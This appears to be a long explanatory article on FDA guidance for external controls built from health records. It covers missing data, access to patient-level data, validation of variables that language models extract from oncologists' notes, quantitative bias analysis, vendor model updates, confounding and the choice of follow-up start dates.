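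For devices, FDA recommends measuring how much data is missing for each variable and, if possible, for each patient. The sponsor should also decide in advance how much missing data would be unacceptable. A limit of 10% for missing progression status would rule out the external control above, where it is missing for 20% of patients.

### Why models learn patterns of care

In discussing measurements that change over time, FDA notes that doctors test sicker patients more often. Whether a patient has a test result is therefore informative, whatever the result was. A model trained on health records will use that information if it helps predict the outcome.

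Health records can miss disease progression when a hospital scans only some of its patients. In an invented example, 45 of every 100 patients at each of two hospitals have progression. Hospital A scans everyone after three months. Hospital B scans only the 50 patients whose doctors suspect progression and finds it in 40, so the other five cases go unrecorded.

A developer trains a model on B's records, where 80% of scanned patients and no unscanned patients have recorded progression. If the model relies mainly on whether a patient had a scan, it will do well when tested on more of B's records, because they have the same gaps. At A, where every patient has a scan, it will predict progression in about 80 of 100 patients instead of 45, because the link between scans and progression in B's records depends on when B's doctors order scans.

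A real model would use many variables, so the error would probably be smaller and harder to notice. The developer could look for it by testing the model at hospitals with different scanning habits, or by checking how much its predictions depend on the number of tests and visits.

If a language model that only reads notes is instructed to answer either "progression" or "no progression", it has to pick one even when the chart has no information about progression. The sponsor in the running example should add a third answer, "not documented", and count how often the model uses it. The next section, on validation, covers whether the model chooses correctly among the three.

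### Linking records and tracing values to their source

Linking a patient's records from several places can fill some gaps. One approach requires an exact match on one or more identifiers. Another accepts a partial match, such as the first letters of a name, which finds more matches but risks combining the records of two different people. A false match could record a living patient as dead, and a missed match could leave a death out of a patient's record. The FDA wants sponsors to report these errors and, when they use partial matching, to test whether stricter or looser rules change the findings.

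Removing names from the data makes it harder to link a patient's records across hospitals. A patient who visited three hospitals may appear in a de-identified database as three people, each with only part of the history. Databases that combine records from many hospitals also convert them into a common format, which rarely keeps all the original information. Some fields are optional, so one hospital may fill them in while another leaves them empty. If the format leaves out doctors' notes, the sponsor can't use a language model to extract evidence from them.

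Traceability means being able to follow a value in the final dataset back to its source. In the running example, a reviewer might start with one patient marked "progression" on 14 March. The trail should lead to the model version and instructions that produced the mark, then to the sentence in the oncologist's note, and finally to the note in the hospital's own system. It should also show any later change to the value and the reason for it.

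Sponsors often buy data that another company has already cleaned and combined. FDA recommends that device sponsors keep an audit trail from the first version of the data they received and get as much of the earlier history as possible from the seller. If the seller refuses, the sponsor should tell FDA who has the information. FDA may still consider the data, but it warns that the missing history can make the evidence more uncertain.

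If a model extracts data from notes, FDA asks in its final drug guidance for some of the same details about the model as in its 2025 draft on AI. The protocol should also state whether experts supervised the model's training and explain how using the model affects data quality.

### What to document and fix before seeing outcomes

When researchers write the protocol for a study of past patients, the outcomes already exist, unlike in a new trial. The sponsor may be able to look at them and could then choose definitions that favor its product, perhaps without realizing it.

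Small analytic choices can change a study's result. FDA notes that requiring two recorded diagnoses of a heart attack instead of one may greatly reduce the number of cases. In the running example, leaving out the 80 patients with no information makes the new drug look 2.5 percentage points better, while counting them as "no progression" makes it look 10 points worse. A sponsor that has seen both results can easily justify choosing the first.

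For drugs, FDA asks sponsors to submit the protocol and statistical analysis plan before conducting the study. These should fix the following:

- who qualifies for the study, and which dates count as the start and end of follow-up
- how the sponsor will identify treatments, outcomes and covariates in this data source
- how it will validate those definitions and handle missing data
- how it will check and process the data on the way to the final dataset

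The protocol should explain why the sponsor chose the source, how that health system diagnoses and treats the disease, and how well the source captured similar variables in earlier studies. If the data come from another country, the sponsor should explain why the findings would apply to US patients. The protocol should also disclose known confounders that are missing from the data.

The device guidance is stricter about access. FDA says sponsors should not have access to the outcome results while they develop the protocol, and should timestamp and explain every later revision. FDA also suggests hiding outcomes from people who assess missing data or build the model used to make the groups comparable. In one device submission with a control group from a registry, FDA reviewed the results of that balancing step before the sponsor analyzed any outcomes.

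The sponsor in the running example could follow the same rule by developing its language model on other patients' charts and not running it on the 400 study charts until the plan is final. It can still count how many of the 400 patients had a scan within six months, as long as nobody reads the scan results. From that count, the sponsor would discover most of the missing data problem early enough to choose another source.

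For devices, FDA recommends that sponsors submit the protocol and a report assessing the data's relevance and reliability, and keep other documents, such as audit rules and records of data transfers, ready for inspection. A sponsor that uses the same database again may be able to reuse parts of an earlier assessment. But FDA epidemiologist Amanda Gaylord said at the town hall that a new question or patient population can change whether the data are suitable, so sponsors should discuss reuse with the agency.

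### The dispute over patient-level data

Patient-level data have a separate entry for each patient, even if the data holder has removed names and other identifying details. Aggregate data contain only totals, such as "260 of 400 patients had progression". People debating access often confuse removing names with removing the individual entries, but the two have very different consequences for a reviewer.

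| What FDA receives | Can FDA rerun the analysis? | Can someone check a value against the chart? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable patient-level data | Yes | Yes, with access to the charts |
| De-identified patient-level data | Yes | Only if the data holder can link each entry to its chart |
| Totals only | No | Only through the data holder |

In December 2025, the FDA announced that for certain device submissions it would accept real-world evidence without always requiring identifiable data on individual patients. The agency said its earlier requirement had made most large databases impractical to use. Reviewers would now judge the strength of the evidence in each application.

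The device guidance issued that week is more cautious than the announcement. FDA still says sponsors should try to get patient-level data where the data are accessible. Sponsors who can't get them should explain how this affects the evidence and consider whether the data holder could send the data directly to FDA. Failure to get the data "does not preclude FDA's evaluation", but FDA doesn't promise to find the evidence convincing. *Awash in Data?*, an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, concludes that the remaining demands for documentation may significantly limit the effect of the change.

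The December announcement made no immediate change for drugs, because FDA said only that it intended to consider updating its guidance for drugs and biological products. In 2026 it asked for feedback on ways to help sponsors submit patient-level data for these products more effectively, according to *FDA seeks input on addressing patient-level data challenges for RWD/RWE*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. That wording suggests that FDA still wants patient-level data for drugs and hopes to make them easier to provide, so totals alone may not be enough.

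The format of the data is one practical obstacle that FDA had already looked at. In April 2025, it asked for comments on using FHIR, a standard for exchanging health information, for study data created from real-world sources, according to Covington's *FDA requests comments on substantial proposed changes to data standards* (2025).

### The case for large databases

The argument for wider access is that millions of records already exist, but many holders can't or won't release identifiable data. Cancer registries, insurers and hospital networks follow patients whom trials rarely include, often for longer than a trial could. For a rare disease, a national registry may be the only source with enough patients. If the FDA insists on data that the holder won't release, a sponsor may have to collect similar information again at great expense or do without.

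To support its announcement, FDA reported that 35 drugs, biological products or vaccines had included real-world evidence in their applications since 2016, compared with more than 250 device authorizations. The demand for patient-level data can't explain this difference, because by FDA's own account it applied to devices too, so the figures don't show that it was the main obstacle. One likely reason for the difference is the stricter legal standard for drugs, and FDA also authorizes many more devices than drugs.

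A better argument comes from FDA's Sentinel System, in which the organizations that hold the data run the agency's queries, so the records stay with them. But FDA chooses those queries and can send more, which it can't do when a sponsor submits only a table of totals.

### The case for rerunning and auditing

A reviewer who has only the totals can't see what happened to the 80 patients without information, count duplicate patients, or try another definition of progression. These checks matter because a sponsor has many reasonable choices to make and a financial interest in the result. The FDA asks drug sponsors to add comments explaining each step in the programs they submit, and these comments are much more useful to a reviewer who can also run the programs on the data.

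Adding patients doesn't remove the need for such checks. Suppose a database overstates progression by five percentage points because healthy patients skip their scans. With 400 patients and a rate near 60%, the margin of error is also about five points, so a careful reader would be unsure of the result. With 40,000 patients, the margin shrinks to about half a point but the five-point bias remains, so the wrong result would appear much more certain.

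Rerunning the analysis also won't reveal whether the language model misread a note, because the error is already in the patient-level dataset. Only someone who can open the chart will find it, so a working link to the source matters more to FDA than identifying details. In the drug guidance, FDA mentions linkage tokens, which are codes that replace a patient's identity, as one way to keep that link after de-identification.

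How much access FDA needs should depend on what the evidence is for. Totals from a registry may be enough to show how common a disease is or to put an unexpected side effect in context. When an external control is the main evidence that a drug works, as in the running example, FDA should have de-identified patient-level data and a way to have someone check a sample of charts. Although names should be kept out of a submission to protect privacy, privacy is a weak reason to prevent all checking.

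Doctors' notes make this harder because they often contain names and other personal details. A hospital network might keep its notes in-house, run the sponsor's language model on its own computers, and give the sponsor only the outputs. FDA could then rerun the comparison, but it could not rerun the model on the notes. Before buying the data, the sponsor should settle whether the network will retain the notes and the model's outputs and let independent oncologists or FDA inspectors see them.

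## Validating the variables a model extracts from records

Even when health records are fit for use, a sponsor has to turn codes and doctors' notes into study variables, such as whether a patient's cancer progressed, and then measure how often those variables are wrong. FDA calls this second step validation, and it usually means comparing the extracted values with what trained people find when they read the charts.

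The FDA asks for two definitions of each important variable. The conceptual definition describes a condition in medical terms. For anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, it might require a sudden onset, rapid worsening, and certain signs in the skin and in the heart or lungs. The operational definition is the procedure for finding the condition in a particular data source, perhaps by searching for an emergency visit with a certain diagnosis code.

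For tumors, the two definitions can differ widely. Cancer trials use standard criteria such as RECIST, which rely on measurements from scans, to judge response and progression. FDA notes that routine records don't typically capture those judgments. The sponsor in the running example might instead count progression whenever the treating oncologist recorded it. FDA would want the sponsor to justify that substitute and discuss it with the review division. Chart review can show whether a language model found what oncologists wrote, but not whether a trial radiologist would have agreed with them.

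### Rules, trained classifiers and language models

A rule selects patients by codes, test results or prescriptions. In FDA's example, a broad rule for neural tube defects in infants accepts diagnosis codes from hospitals and outpatient clinics. It finds most affected infants but also flags many unaffected ones. A rule that accepts only hospital codes, or also requires a code for surgical repair, has a higher positive predictive value (PPV) but misses many affected infants. For a rare outcome, one approach FDA describes is to use a broad rule and then check the chart of every flagged patient.

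A classifier learns from charts that people have labeled. It gives each new chart a probability of being a case, and the developer chooses the cutoff above which a patient counts as one. A lower cutoff finds more true cases but also adds false ones. *Deep Learning Models to Screen Electronic Health Records*, published in October 2025, tested three such models on records of people in Manitoba with stage 4 cancer. The two better models found 87% to 94% of progression in breast cancer but 73% to 79% in colorectal cancer. A sponsor therefore can't assume that a model validated in one cancer will work as well in another.

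A large language model can work without labeled charts. The developer writes instructions that define the variable and list the allowed answers, and the model reads the notes and returns an answer in a fixed format. If the chart is long, the system often has to select which documents the model will read. In *Evaluation of large language model (LLM)-based clinical abstraction of electronic health records*, from the company Tempus, lung cancer patients had an average of 248 pages each, and the system first selected 16 documents. If that step leaves out the note that mentions progression, the model can't find it. The people checking the model should read the whole chart, because they would miss the same note if they saw only the selected documents.

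Language models can also invent values. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026), the protocol for a prostate cancer study, guards against this by linking every extracted value to its source document. If extraction keeps failing for a patient, the researchers will record the values as missing.

In the running example, the sponsor's model can answer "progression", "no progression" or "not documented", and the sponsor has to check all three answers. In this hypothetical test, oncologists read 300 charts in full.

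| | Experts: progression | Experts: no progression | Experts: not documented |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model: progression | 141 | 3 | 3 |
| Model: no progression | 3 | 84 | 24 |
| Model: not documented | 6 | 3 | 33 |
| Total | 150 | 90 | 60 |

The model classifies 258 charts correctly, or 86%. Its most damaging mistake is to treat 24 charts with no information about progression as evidence that the cancer hadn't progressed. Among patients with a documented answer, the progression rate is 62.5% (150 of 240) according to the experts but 57% (147 of 258) according to the model, which would make the older treatments look better than they were. A sponsor that tested the model only on charts with a clear answer would miss this problem.

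### What FDA asks for when the outcome comes from records

In its final guidance of July 2024, FDA says it expects sponsors to validate the outcome and considers checking every patient the most rigorous approach. Where that isn't feasible, a sponsor can check every patient the model flags, or check a sample and estimate the error rates. The choice should depend on how certain the answer needs to be and how much the errors could change the study's conclusion.

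Many validation studies report only positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that are real. FDA says a high PPV may be enough when a method misses very few cases, while a moderate or low PPV may mean that the sponsor should check every flagged case. PPV alone is inadequate for common events or for the worsening of a condition, such as cancer progression, because there are likely to be many false positives and many missed cases.

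FDA recommends a standard review procedure with trained reviewers and a measure of how well they agree. It also suggests hiding each patient's treatment from the reviewers, since knowing it may change how they read an ambiguous note. All the charts in the running example come from past patients on older treatments, so hiding the treatment would make little difference, but the sponsor can still avoid telling the reviewers the study question.

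A sponsor may rely on an earlier validation study, ideally one that used the same data source and similar patients. The sponsor should explain in the protocol how it will choose charts, what the reference standard is and which performance measures it will report.

### Choosing which charts to review

For *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), a dataset that language models extracted from hospital discharge summaries, three doctors checked the extractions against the source text. The researchers assumed 80% accuracy and wanted a margin of error of six percentage points with 95% confidence, so they needed 171 cases for each section of the summaries (1.96² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.06²). Accuracy for individual items ranged from 92.2% to 99.8%.

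That sample size is reasonable for estimating overall accuracy but too small for estimating sensitivity when the outcome is uncommon. If 10% of patients had the outcome, 171 random charts would include only about 17 of them. To estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within six percentage points, the sponsor would need about 96 true cases, which would take about 960 random charts.

Reviewing a larger share of the flagged charts than of the unflagged ones saves work, but the sponsor has to adjust the calculation for it. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients had an event, and a model has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. It correctly flags 900 of the patients with events and wrongly flags 450 of the other 9,000, for a total of 1,350 flagged patients and a PPV of 67%. The 8,650 unflagged patients include 100 whose events the model missed.

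The sponsor reviews all 1,350 flagged charts and a random tenth of the others, 865 charts. Reviewers confirm 900 events in the flagged charts and find 10 missed events in the sample. If the sponsor combines all the reviewed charts without weighting them, the model seems to have found 900 of 910 events, a sensitivity of 99%. But each unflagged chart in the sample represents ten patients, so the best estimate is 100 missed events and a sensitivity of 90%. Combining the charts without weighting would also make specificity appear to be 66% instead of 95%.

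*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for this correction and its uncertainty. The method gives a 95% confidence interval of 83% to 94% for sensitivity in the example. If the sponsor had reviewed only 173 unflagged charts and found two missed events, the estimate would still be 90%, but the interval would be 70% to 97%. Tang and colleagues applied the method to breast cancer recurrence in 3,336 patients, reviewing 125 to 175 unflagged charts for each outcome. Their formulas assume that chart reviewers never make mistakes.

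### When the reviewers disagree or are wrong

In double abstraction, two people read the same chart without seeing each other's answers or the model's. The share of charts on which they agree can be misleading because some agreement happens by chance. If each reviewer finds progression in 10% of charts, they would agree on 82% by chance alone. The kappa statistic measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the reviewers achieved. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement.

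The reasons for disagreement also matter, because better instructions can correct a model's extraction errors but not ambiguity in the chart, which limits the accuracy of any method. Under the *CONTEXT-PCa* protocol, two clinically trained reviewers will read the charts of at least 200 patients after the developers have finalized the model's instructions. The researchers will then separate extraction errors from cases where the source is ambiguous.

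Even a low error rate among reviewers can make a model look less accurate than it is. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients had an event, and the model classifies every patient correctly. The reviewers recognize all 1,000 events but also wrongly record an event in 2% of the other patients, or 180 people. The model would appear to have missed those 180, so its measured sensitivity would be 1,000 of 1,180, or about 85%.

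Language models have exposed mistakes made by human reviewers. *Large Language Models for Accurate Medical Chart Abstraction* (2026) tested 22 models on 2,416 reports of stroke procedures from three hospitals. Experts examined the cases where answers differed and found that the best model had outperformed staff without clinical training in seven of eight categories. In *Identification of Long-Term Care Facility Residence From Admission Notes*, a language model also exposed human mistakes, at a site where one research assistant had reviewed each note.

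However, rechecking only the disagreements favors the model. Every disagreement initially counts as a model error, so a recheck can only raise the model's score. It also misses charts where the model and the reviewer made the same mistake, so a sponsor should have experts recheck a random sample of charts on which the two agreed.

### How errors change the apparent effect of a drug

The observed event rate combines true cases that the model finds and false ones that it adds:

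observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives a correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example with 10,000 patients, the model flags 13.5% of them. The corrected rate is (0.135 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 10%, which is the true rate. If the formula gives a negative rate, the error rates from the validation study can't be right for these patients.

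Suppose a drug halves the risk of the event, from 10% in untreated patients to 5% in treated ones. The true risk ratio, one rate divided by the other, is 0.50. With the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, the model flags 9.25% of treated patients and 13.5% of untreated ones. The measured ratio is therefore 0.69, which makes the drug seem much less effective than it is.

False positives cause this distortion. If specificity were perfect and sensitivity only 0.60 in both groups, the model would find event rates of 3% and 6%, and the ratio would still be 0.50. That is why FDA says high specificity may matter more than high sensitivity when a study estimates a risk ratio. Al-Faruque reported that this advice was new in the final guidance. The advice doesn't apply to the difference between the rates, which would shrink from five percentage points to three. Missed cases also make the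 estimate less precise because they leave fewer events to analyze.

Extraction errors usually make a drug's effect look smaller if the model is equally accurate in both groups, but they can make an effect appear where none exists if its accuracy differs. Suppose the drug does nothing and 10% of each group has the event. If sensitivity is 0.80 in treated patients and 0.90 in controls, and specificity is 0.95 in both, the model flags 12.5% of treated patients and 13.5% of controls. The ratio is 0.93, so the drug appears to prevent some events. FDA's guidance raises the possibility that doctors monitor the two groups differently, which could cause such a difference in sensitivity.

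Correcting both groups' rates with the average sensitivity of 0.85 gives 9.4% and 10.6%, a ratio of 0.88, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected result. Sponsors should therefore report sensitivity and specificity separately for each treatment group. PPV cannot replace these measures because it also depends on how common events are. For the drug that halved the risk, PPV would be 67% in controls and 49% in treated patients, who had fewer events, even though the model was equally accurate in both groups.

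In the running example, the language model's errors affect only the past patients, so accuracy differs between the groups. The sponsor therefore can't assume that the errors will merely make its drug look less effective.

### Quantitative bias analysis

The correction formula gives one result for each set of error rates, but a validation study only estimates those rates. Quantitative bias analysis repeats the correction with a range of plausible rates to show how much the result could change. FDA recommends including such an analysis in the protocol and choosing the performance measures in advance. A sponsor can use the analysis to decide whether a study is feasible, or later to interpret the results.

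For the drug whose true ratio was 0.50, the sponsor observes event rates of 9.25% and 13.5%. Different assumptions about the model's accuracy give these results:

| Assumed accuracy | Treated | Controls | Risk ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95 in both groups | 5.0% | 10.0% | 0.50 |
| Sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.97 in both groups | 7.2% | 12.1% | 0.60 |
| Sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.93 in both groups | 2.7% | 7.8% | 0.35 |
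| Specificity 0.95 in both; sensitivity 0.80 in treated, 0.90 in controls | 5.7% | 10.0% | 0.57 |

A two-point change in specificity shifts the ratio more than a ten-point drop in sensitivity among treated patients, because most patients never had the event and even a small false positive rate adds many cases. The sponsor can also calculate how low sensitivity among treated patients would have to be for the drug to have no effect. With everything else as in the first row, the answer is about 0.48. If a validation study found sensitivity of 0.85 or more in that group, it would be very unlikely that missed events explain the apparent effect.

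More elaborate versions draw thousands of combinations of error rates from the ranges the validation study supports, then report the spread of corrected results, which is no more reliable than those ranges.

The method can also show that a sponsor has reviewed too few charts to tell whether a new drug is better than older treatments. In the earlier illustration of the credibility assessment, the language model had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, and it found progression in 65% of past patients. The formula corrects this to 60%. But the confidence interval for specificity ran from about 72% to 86%, so the corrected rate could be between 55% and 63%. If 60% of the trial's patients had progression, the new drug could be five percentage points worse than the older treatments or three points better.

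### Language models compared with human abstractors

Studies of language models often report an F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV into one number. A sponsor can't use F1 to correct a result. The model in the 10,000-patient example has a sensitivity of 90%, a PPV of 67% and an F1 of 0.77. A model with a sensitivity of 67% and a PPV of 90% would have the same F1, but it would flag 7.4% of patients instead of 13.5%.

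The cancer data company Flatiron Health tested how well a language model identified disease progression from patient charts in 14 cancers. *More Personalized Medicine Possible Using Large Language Models* (Borfitz, 2025) reports that the model was based on Anthropic's Claude. Flatiron Health scored both the model and an expert human abstractor against a second expert who read the charts independently. This comparison shows whether the model disagrees with experts more often than they disagree with each other. The model and the human abstractor had similar F1 scores, and their data produced nearly identical estimates of how long patients lived without progression.

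The model did less well in endometrial cancer, melanoma and liver cancer, where it had trouble telling early progression from the tests that first diagnosed advanced disease. Aaron Cohen, who presented the study, told Borfitz that humans and language models tend to have difficulty with the same cases. If so, comparing their answers will miss some of the mistakes they share.

Flatiron's researchers turned this approach into a framework called VALID (Estevez, Singh and colleagues, 2025, *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data*). Researchers using it compare each variable with expert abstraction, run automatic checks for implausible or contradictory values, and repeat a known analysis with the extracted data. They also compare accuracy between groups of patients.

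Ward, Qian and colleagues applied VALID to data that language models had extracted for 373,524 patients with prostate cancer and presented the results at a conference in May 2026. They tested each variable on 349 to 500 patients whose charts two people had abstracted. The models' F1 scores were 0.5% to 2.1% below the abstractors'. Median survival in one treatment group was 25.3 months in the model-extracted data and 24.4 months in the human-abstracted data.

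Replication is a useful check, but it can miss errors that cancel out. If a model misses 450 of 1,000 true events and wrongly adds 450 others, its overall event rate is correct even though it found only 55% of the true events. A sponsor also needs absolute error rates for a bias analysis, and can't determine them from a small gap between a model and a human.

*Large language models for cancer registry abstraction* (Fuchs, Satusky and colleagues, 2026), a University of North Carolina study, reports less favorable results. It compared five models with a hospital cancer registry for 5,939 patients with seven types of cancer. The best models had F1 scores of about 0.8 for variables such as tumor grade and stage. They got the exact date of diagnosis or first treatment right only about 55% of the time, and came within 30 days about 85% of the time. The models date from 2025 or earlier and received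 general registry instructions without examples, so newer or better-prepared models might do better. Still, date errors matter for an outcome such as progression within six months, because a mistake of a few weeks can move a patient across the six-month limit.

In *Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied breast cancer surgery at five Korean hospitals. Doctors abstracted 1,366 cases by hand, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet processed 1,734 others. In a check of 900 values from 50 of the model's cases, 90.8% were correct. This was just above the researchers' 90% threshold, but with that sample size, the true figure could easily be below it. The model also failed to combine the information correctly for 122 of the 260 patients who had several operations.

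Kang and colleagues reported that the model cut doctors' work from about 1,025 hours to 96. But the doctors had collected 89 variables and the model only 31, so the real saving was probably smaller. The model's data included 41 survival events, compared with 11 in the manual data. The two groups contained different patients, so this doesn't show that the model was better at finding these events. A fairer test would have given the same charts to the doctors and the model.

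### FDA's Sentinel work on free text

FDA has also paid for research on these methods through Sentinel, its system for monitoring drug safety. In *Use of Clinical Notes to Assess Neuropsychiatric Events After Montelukast Initiation*, Jaffe, Berliner and colleagues (2026) studied 109,076 patients with asthma who started montelukast or an inhaled steroid. Montelukast carries FDA's most prominent warning because of reports of suicidal thoughts and other psychiatric effects. The researchers ran the study with insurance claims alone, then added coded health record data, and finally added information that a language-processing model had extracted from notes.

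The researchers identified 20% more patients with psychiatric or sleep-related events when they used the notes than when they used the coded data. Experts had checked the extraction on 600 notes. Using the notes also moved the estimated difference between the drugs closer to zero. Better information about patients' earlier health could explain that shift, but so could false positives spread across both groups. Accuracy figures for each drug would help to tell the two explanations apart. Because 39.5% of patients had no notes with relevant information, the researchers ran another analysis that accounted for whether a patient had any.

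Another Sentinel project used language processing to help people review charts faster. *A chart review process aided by natural language processing* (Wang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) examined how well insurance codes identify intentional self-harm among 62,129 patients with obesity. Software highlighted relevant words in the notes, and two trained reviewers made the decisions. The reviewers first read the same 30 charts and agreed on all of them, so they divided up the rest. On a subset of charts, the median review took 6.0 minutes with highlighting and 11.4 without.

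The researchers reviewed charts in batches of ten, half from patients whom the codes had flagged. Their rule was to stop once they could tell whether PPV was above or below 75%. After 120 charts, PPV was 60%, with an interval of 47% to 72%, so the codes had clearly failed. To test the rule, the researchers continued to 530 charts, and PPV rose only to 63%. Stopping at 120 charts would have avoided 77% of the reviews.

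Sensitivity was much less certain. The estimate was 93% (interval 21% to 94%) after 120 charts and 82% (interval 49% to 92%) after all 530. Most of the drop comes from the only missed case the reviewers found among the 265 unflagged charts, each of which represented about 54 patients. The researchers also assumed that 47,308 patients with no sign of self-harm in their claims or notes had no event. Stopping chart review once PPV is clear can save a lot of work, but a sponsor that needs sensitivity for a bias analysis should base its stopping rule on sensitivity too.

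The reasons for the false positives would help anyone writing instructions for a language model. Of 98 wrongly flagged patients, 28 had notes that mentioned self-harm only to record that there was no sign of it. Another 18 had harmed themselves more than 90 days earlier, and 16 had taken an overdose without meaning to hurt themselves.

Wang and colleagues validated the codes without regard to any particular drug, so that other studies could use the results. They acknowledge that bias analyses are more realistic when they use separate accuracy figures for the treated and comparison groups.

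### When a vendor changes the model

A validation result applies to one version of a model, with one set of instructions and one method of selecting documents. Companies that offer language models over the internet regularly replace old versions. Two versions that are each 95% accurate could disagree on as many as 10% of charts, so similar accuracy doesn't mean they produce the same data.

An update is most dangerous halfway through a study. If the old version has a sensitivity of 0.90 on the controls' charts and the new one has a sensitivity of 0.80 on the treated patients' charts, a useless drug appears to prevent events, as in the calculation above. The sponsor should run one version on every chart in the comparison, ideally over a short period, and then lock the results. This isn't always possible. The study of admission notes from several health systems had to use different versions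 of one model at different sites.

Fixing the model version may not be enough, because a hosting service can add its own instructions. Fuchs and colleagues found that one openly available model failed to return answers through the required software tool in about a quarter of its attempts. A related model's output included hidden instructions from the hosting service stating that it had no access to tools, which probably explained the failures. A sponsor that runs an openly available model on its own computers can keep both the model and all its instructions unchanged. Using an open model may reduce accuracy only slightly, since the larger of the two tested often came close to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best model overall.

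If a sponsor can't keep the model, it can at least keep the input documents, instructions, settings and every output. FDA could then rerun the statistical analysis and compare the saved outputs with the charts. Because a language model can give different answers for the same chart, the sponsor should also run the model on the test charts several times and report how often the answers change.

Before using a new version of the model, the sponsor should run it on the old test charts, have experts examine the differences, and recalculate sensitivity and specificity. If the sponsor then rewrites the model's instructions to correct the mistakes it found, it needs new charts for the final test. In its guidance on health records, FDA asks sponsors to report when and why data holders changed their processes during the study period, and a supplier's model update seems to count as such a change.

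Some vendors don't allow even this much checking. *From Manual Search to Artificial Intelligence* used proprietary software to read notes and couldn't independently validate it, so it checked whether the results looked plausible compared with published studies. This may be enough to describe how patients move through the health system. It would be weak support for a drug approval, because a plausible result can still be off by a few percentage points, which can be the difference between an effective drug and an ineffective one.

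## From model output to a claim about treatment effect

With complete records and a language model that reads them as well as an oncologist, the sponsor in the running example would know how many past patients had progression on the older treatments. It still wouldn't know how many people in its own trial would have had progression on those treatments, and the claim that the drug works depends on that number.

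Nobody can observe it, so the sponsor has to estimate it from other people, and confounding can distort the estimate.

### Why an accurate prediction is not evidence of an effect

A hypothetical drug has no effect. Frailty raises the risk of death from 10% to 30%, but frailty isn't recorded in the patients' records. Doctors prefer to give the drug to fitter patients, so 20% of treated patients are frail, compared with 50% of controls.

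| | Treated | Controls |
|---|---:|---:|
| Frail patients | 200 | 500 |
| Deaths among them (30%) | 60 | 150 |
| Other patients | 800 | 500 |
| Deaths among them (10%) | 80 | 50 |
| All deaths per 1,000 patients | 140 | 200 |

The risk ratio is 14% divided by 20%, or 0.70. The useless drug seems to prevent 30% of deaths.

A model trained on these records would predict a 14% risk of death for treated patients and 20% for controls. Both predictions would be accurate for new patients at the same hospitals as long as doctors kept choosing whom to treat in the same way, so the model would pass an accuracy test on those patients. But if the doctors had given the drug to all 1,000 controls, 200 of them would still have died.

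Random assignment prevents this problem because it puts about the same share of frail people in each group, whether or not anyone records frailty. Without random assignment, the case for a causal effect has to come from the study's design and knowledge of the disease. According to *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (Yang, Gamalo and Fu, 2026), AI can improve measurement and modeling but can't replace study design or knowledge of the disease.

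### Describing the trial the sponsor can't run

Target trial emulation is a way to plan such a study. Researchers first write the protocol of the randomized trial that would ideally answer the question, and then imitate each part of it as closely as the data allow. Miguel Hernán and James Robins proposed the framework in 2016, according to *Target trial emulation studies in oncology*. For the running example, the plan might look like this:

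| Part of the protocol | Ideal randomized trial | What the sponsor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | People whose cancer has returned and who are well enough for more treatment | Apply the same criteria to past patients, where the records allow |
| Treatments | New drug or an older treatment | New drug in the trial, older treatments in the records |
| Assignment | Random | Adjust for recorded differences |
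| Start of follow-up | Day of assignment | First dose in both groups |
| Outcome | Progression within six months on scheduled scans | Scheduled scans in the trial, ordinary scans and notes for past patients |
| Effect to estimate | Difference in progression rates | The same difference, for people like the trial's participants |

Writing the plan down shows where the two columns differ, which here is mostly in the assignment and the outcome, but it doesn't remove those differences.

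The FDA's draft guidance *Real-World Evidence* (2024) mentions target trial emulation as one possible approach but says the agency does not endorse any particular one. It also asks for a causal diagram, a drawing of which factors the sponsor believes influence which others. In the frailty example, arrows would run from frailty to both the choice of treatment and death. A sponsor that drew them early would know it needed a data source with some measure of frailty.

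That draft covers non-interventional studies, in which patients receive a marketed drug in ordinary care and no protocol assigns their treatment. The sponsor in the running example gives an unapproved drug under a protocol, so its study is an externally controlled trial. FDA's draft *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials* (2023) covers such trials.

### Starting follow-up at the same point

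FDA calls the start of follow-up, or time zero, a "specific and difficult challenge" in externally controlled trials. If time zero differs between the groups, an ineffective drug can appear to save lives.

In FDA's example, follow-up starts when an earlier treatment fails. People in the trial must survive from that day until their first dose to be included in the analysis, but the controls have no such requirement. Researchers call this waiting period immortal time because nobody who counts as treated can die during it.

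Suppose two identical groups of 100 people have a cancer that has returned, and a drug for it does nothing. In each group, 10 people die in the first few weeks and 20 more die later in the year. The trial enrolls only the 90 people in the first group who survive the first few weeks, so its death rate is 20 of 90, or 22%. The second group serves as the controls and includes the early deaths, so its rate is 30 of 100, or 30%. The risk ratio is 0.74 even though the drug has no effect.

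The sponsor could start follow-up at the first dose in both groups, but past patients who had no further treatment have no such date. Others had several treatments in a row and could enter the comparison at any of them. If the sponsor used each past patient's last treatment, follow-up would start at the treatment closest to death. A fairer rule would use the first treatment each patient started after meeting all the trial's entry criteria.

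The FDA considers time zero easier to set when treatment follows a distinct event, such as a stroke. When treatment follows a gradual change, such as worsening heart failure, there may be no suitable date.

Changes in diagnosis can cause a similar error. Doctors once diagnosed some genetic disorders from symptoms but now find them earlier with a test. Participants in a new trial would then live longer after diagnosis than historical controls, even if the drug had no effect on survival.

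### Choosing the controls before the trial starts

FDA recommends that sponsors of a trial without a control group choose the external control and finalize the protocol before the trial begins. Suppose 58% of the trial's participants have progression, and three databases give progression rates of 55%, 60% and 65% on the older treatments. The drug looks three percentage points worse than the older treatments using the first database, two points better using the second and seven points better using the third. A sponsor that already knows the trial's result could choose the third database because it favors the drug, and still justify the choice on other, reasonable grounds.

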